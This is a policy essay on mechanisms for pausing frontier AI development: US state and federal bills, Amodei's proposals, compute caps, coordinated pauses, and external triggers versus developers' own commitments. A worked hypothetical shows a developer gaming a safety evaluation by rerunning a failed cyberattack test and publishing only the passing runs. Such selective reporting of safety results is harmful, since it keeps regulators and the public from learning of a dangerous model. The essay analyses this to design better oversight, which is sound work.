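In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. It would also have required them to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. California can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own framework, but it can't block a release or halt training.

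New York's RAISE Act originally contained a similar ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk. Legislators removed the ban in 2026, along with a requirement for a yearly independent audit, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Earlier negotiations had cut the fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. For comparison, Anthropic took in $3 million about every 23 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce it.

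States are still trying to go further. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Florida wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If Florida succeeds, an outside body will have stopped development as well as sales. California has set up a system for certifying independent AI evaluators, and a later law could require developers to use them.

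### What happened in Congress

In September 2026, two US senators tried to fast-track AI safety bills by unanimous consent, which a single objection can defeat. John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) describes as a "kill switch" bill. Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed mandatory reviews of advanced models. Republican senators blocked Kennedy's bill in mid-September and Warner's at the end of the month. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner promised to keep trying. Both bills expire when a new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

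Senators from both parties had also been negotiating a broader bill. Their draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models but would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats will control both houses from January, and Stanton (2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*) thinks they could pass a bill. President Trump could still veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

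### Amodei's proposals

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for steadily stronger rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared advanced models to airplanes, which must pass technical tests before they may fly. He wanted outside experts to test models above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Under his proposal, the government could then block or reverse a release.

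In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) turned to what happens before release. He promised outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic, much like an employee's, so they could check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the promise.

Amodei pointed out that bank supervisors already work inside some banks. But supervisors knew about problems at Silicon Valley Bank for years without taking enforcement action. An embedded evaluator could tell a regulator about a dangerous test result the same day, which would remove much of the delay in the EU's inquiries. Someone would still need the legal power to stop the work, or a rule would have to make the report itself the trigger.

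In November Amodei called for laws that would also limit how fast AI could improve itself. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones is a small first step toward such a limit, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. If each model takes 60 days to produce the next, a 14-day wait would reduce the number of new models from about six a year to about five. If AI could eventually do the same work in a day, the wait would reduce the number from 365 to about 24. A fixed wait therefore slows development only a little now, but would slow it much more if self-improvement became much faster. It limits only the number of new models, though, and each could still be a large improvement on the last.

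Amodei's proposal to block training at capability thresholds unless safeguards have kept up comes closest to a true external trigger. Evaluators would have to test models at intervals during training, because testing only the finished model would be too late. They would also need clearer thresholds than Anthropic's old ones.

### Pausing together

In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 people have signed. Without calling for a pause, it asks the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", so that a slowdown would be possible if the world needed one. Its stated reason is that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

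The signatories differ on who should go first. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, thinks pacing will work only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good.

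AI companies could agree that if one developer's model fails a safety test, all of them will stop work on similar models until they understand why it failed. This would address the main reason to break a promise to pause: rivals may carry on. But American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, even if their motives are good. Lau and colleagues report that four paying subscribers to AI services have already filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally coordinating a slowdown.

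A government can remove the antitrust problem by ordering the pause itself, because companies that obey a law aren't making an agreement with one another. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but the exemption would need limits, since companies that can lawfully agree to delay new models could use the agreement to keep prices up or shut out a newcomer. Amodei accepts that some useful kinds of coordination will need government support.

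### Controlling the chips

An outside body could also control the computing power that training requires. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent any training run above a set number of calculations. Governments would track advanced chips from the factory to the data center and limit who could buy them. The chips might also have a built-in cap, or stop working without a valid license. The researchers acknowledge that some of this hardware isn't ready.

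Supporters of a limit on computing power prefer it to a test for dangerous abilities because a test can't reveal dangers that nobody has thought to look for. A regulator can also measure computing power easily, even before the model exists. But computing power reflects the size of a training run, not the danger of the model, so a cap would stop harmless models too. It could also miss dangerous ones, since developers increasingly improve models after pretraining and by giving them more computing power when the models are in use.

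Any fixed cap would also become outdated. If better methods halve the computing power needed each year, a model that takes 80 units to train today will take 10 in three years and fall below a cap of 50. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts revise the cap regularly, lowering it whenever a new model matches an older one's abilities with less computing power.

### The two approaches compared

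| | Conditional commitment | External trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who detects the danger | The developer's staff | Outside evaluators or an automatic check, often using the developer's data |
| Who decides to stop | The developer's leaders | A regulator, a court or a rule fixed in advance |
| Who can waive the stop | The developer, by changing its policy | A regulator or legislature, within any limits the law sets |
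| Cost of a breach | Lost trust, and in some places a small fine | Larger fines, a ban on sales or a court order |
| Speed | Hours, if the leaders agree | Immediate if the stop is automatic, or months if officials must investigate |
| Expertise | High | Lower, unless the regulator can hire or borrow experts |
| Reach | One company, wherever it operates | Every developer that works or sells in the territory |

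A conditional commitment does better than an external trigger on speed and expertise, but worse on nearly everything else. Even its speed depends on whether the developer's leaders want to keep the commitment.

### Three weeks before a release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on June 22. Its safety threshold is five successes in ten simulated attacks on company networks, and on June 1 the model succeeds six times.

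If the developer has only promised to wait, its chief executive could postpone the release that afternoon. But six is close to the threshold of five, so someone suggests running the test again. If the model has an even chance of reaching the threshold each time, there is an 87.5 percent chance that at least one of three more runs will fall below it. The developer could truthfully publish that result and leave out the others. It could also add a filter and argue that the model is now safe enough, or rewrite its policy. Unless an employee talks, people outside the company might never learn what happened on June 1.

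Suppose the law forbids the release of any model that reaches the threshold until a regulator accepts its safeguards, and an evaluator works inside the company. The evaluator reports the result on June 2. The developer may ask for more tests, but the evaluator runs them and every run counts. If the regulator takes six weeks to examine the safeguards, the release moves to mid-July, and the developer loses about three weeks even if the model is harmless.

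If a small change in the law let the developer release the model unless the regulator objected within 20 days, the same six-week review would finish about three weeks after customers had started using it. The main burden of a slow review would then shift from the developer to the public. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a proposed US framework for a similar weakness. The framework would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluators couldn't block the model, and the developer could release it if they missed a deadline.

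The law would also have to fix the date of the test. Otherwise a developer that feared the result could schedule the test for June 23.

### Slow governments and stale thresholds

Governments usually know less about AI than the developers do. Christoph calls the AI Office "significantly underresourced" and cites a report that recommended it have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter summarized by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, campaigners and researchers complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, including how much computing power a model used.

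Some of this expertise can come from outside. In his June essay, Amodei suggests that a government could authorize private organizations to evaluate models and could inspect those organizations itself. The evaluators would need protection from the companies they test, because an evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer would have a reason to please it.

Governments can also act quickly, as the US government did with Fable 5. But a government that acts quickly without expertise may stop the wrong model and give its developer no way to fix it. With an automatic trigger, experts can debate the threshold months beforehand.

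Technical thresholds set in law can become outdated before legislators revise them. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission update the AI Act's computing thresholds without full approval by the European Parliament. Developers' own thresholds also become outdated, which is one reason Anthropic has revised its policy so often. A regulator may be slower to notice that a threshold needs changing, but it has no model of its own awaiting release that could bias its decision.

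### Who shapes the rules

Companies influence the laws that bind them. Amodei wrote his proposals as the head of a company that would have to follow them, and Anthropic has promised substantial money to support its legislative proposal on testing. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but a rich company can afford tests and auditors more easily than a small competitor can. Companies can also shape a rule through the facts they supply, since a regulator that doesn't run its own tests has to rely on the companies' results.

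A weak law could be worse than none if, after an accident, a company could argue that it had followed every rule and therefore owed the victims nothing. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, Amodei argues that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued for negligence, and that states should be free to set stricter rules than a federal law. If a federal law overrode state laws, as the Senate draft would have done, companies would need to weaken only one law.

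This objection is a good reason to keep a trigger simple and public. New York's ban on risky releases was in the published bill, so outsiders can see that the state dropped it. It would be harder for them to notice a regulator quietly accepting weaker safeguards.

### The argument about China

A US trigger would not stop a Chinese developer. If American companies had to wait while Chinese ones carried on, the most advanced models might come from a country whose government Americans trust less, and the pause might not reduce the danger. Amodei gives this as one of his reasons for rejecting a general pause.

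The argument's strength depends on how long the pause lasts. He believes the American lead seldom exceeds a year. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a six-week stop would use up about 12 percent of a one-year lead, while a one-year stop would use up all of it. A trigger that let developers resume early would therefore sacrifice much less of the lead than an open-ended halt. But several short stops could add up to a long one, so a regulator would have to track their total length.

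Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to slow China down. Both support bills to tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking technology. Such controls might extend the lead but could also make it harder to persuade China to join an agreement.

A trigger attached to sales can reach foreign companies. The EU can require any developer that sells in Europe to withdraw a model, whether the developer trained it in California or Shanghai. But it can't stop training abroad or recall weights that people have already downloaded.

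An international agreement would avoid the problem if countries could check that others were complying. Some researchers propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the scale of training, with inspectors tracking chips because neither country would trust the other's word. So far the two countries have agreed to a much smaller measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Competition with China is a strong reason not to pause alone for long, but it doesn't justify avoiding a short pause when a developer's closest rivals are other American companies under the same law.

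### The case against pausing

Some people think pausing would be a mistake even if every country agreed to it. AI may speed up the discovery of cures, so more people could die if it is delayed. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The people a delay would harm are as real as the people a pause would protect, and as hard to identify.

The case for a pause also depends on what researchers could learn during it. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He believes researchers can learn much more from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Anyone who doubts safety research will progress that fast has less reason to want a pause. Companies could also keep buying chips and inventing better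 methods during the pause, then improve their models very suddenly when it ended.

The danger that would justify a speed limit is uncertain too. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan find evidence that AI is progressing rapidly toward automating AI research, but they think it is less clear how much automation would speed up the models' improvement. If the effect is small, the limit would delay useful work to prevent a danger that would not have arisen anyway.

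A government that can switch off AI models might do so for bad reasons. It could favor a company whose leaders flatter the president, or punish one that refuses to help with surveillance. Amodei wants the government to be able to block models only for named dangers, with protection against political favoritism. A published threshold and a right of appeal would help, but a government that wanted to abuse the power could probably still do so.

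These arguments are stronger against a general halt than against a trigger for particular dangers, which requires little beyond testing if no model sets it off. The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose developers release 20 models a year, one of them dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of dangerous models but also flags 10 percent of harmless ones. It would stop about two harmless models for every dangerous one it caught. If each stop lasted six weeks, the test would delay harmless models by a total of about 11 weeks a year. Most people would probably accept that delay to prevent a catastrophe but not a minor nuisance, so the trigger should be limited to severe dangers.

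### Giving a developer's own threshold legal force

Mixed designs are meant to combine the developer's knowledge with an outsider's power. Under the AI Act, a developer in talks with the AI Office can offer to take steps against a serious risk, and the Commission can then make the offer legally binding. The developer designs the remedy but can no longer drop it at will. This happens only after the Commission is concerned, which may be late.

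A draft bill in the US House of Representatives starts earlier, requiring the largest developers to publish their own safety frameworks and undergo outside audits twice a year. Breaking the law would bring fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The maximum fine would be about 0.5 percent of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter, so a company in a close race might pay it rather than comply. The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years.

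California can already fine a developer that ignores its own framework, which comes close to enforcing the developer's promises. But the developer can rewrite the framework. Anthropic also keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the documents the law requires, so the law may not cover a promise that appears only in the policy.

A stronger version would require a developer to register its threshold with a regulator before training begins. The developer could loosen the threshold for later models but not for that one. An outside evaluator would run the tests, and crossing the threshold would stop the work automatically. Only the regulator could lift the stop early, and it would have to publish its reasons. In the invented case, the developer could still have chosen five successes out of ten as its limit, but it couldn't have kept rerunning the test until it got the result it wanted.

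Developers would then have a reason to register thresholds that no model was likely to reach. The law would need to set a minimum standard, as Congress did when it barred bank regulators from setting the lowest capital threshold below 2 percent. Legislators would have to agree on what counts as too dangerous, and New York's experience suggests this would be the hardest part to pass.
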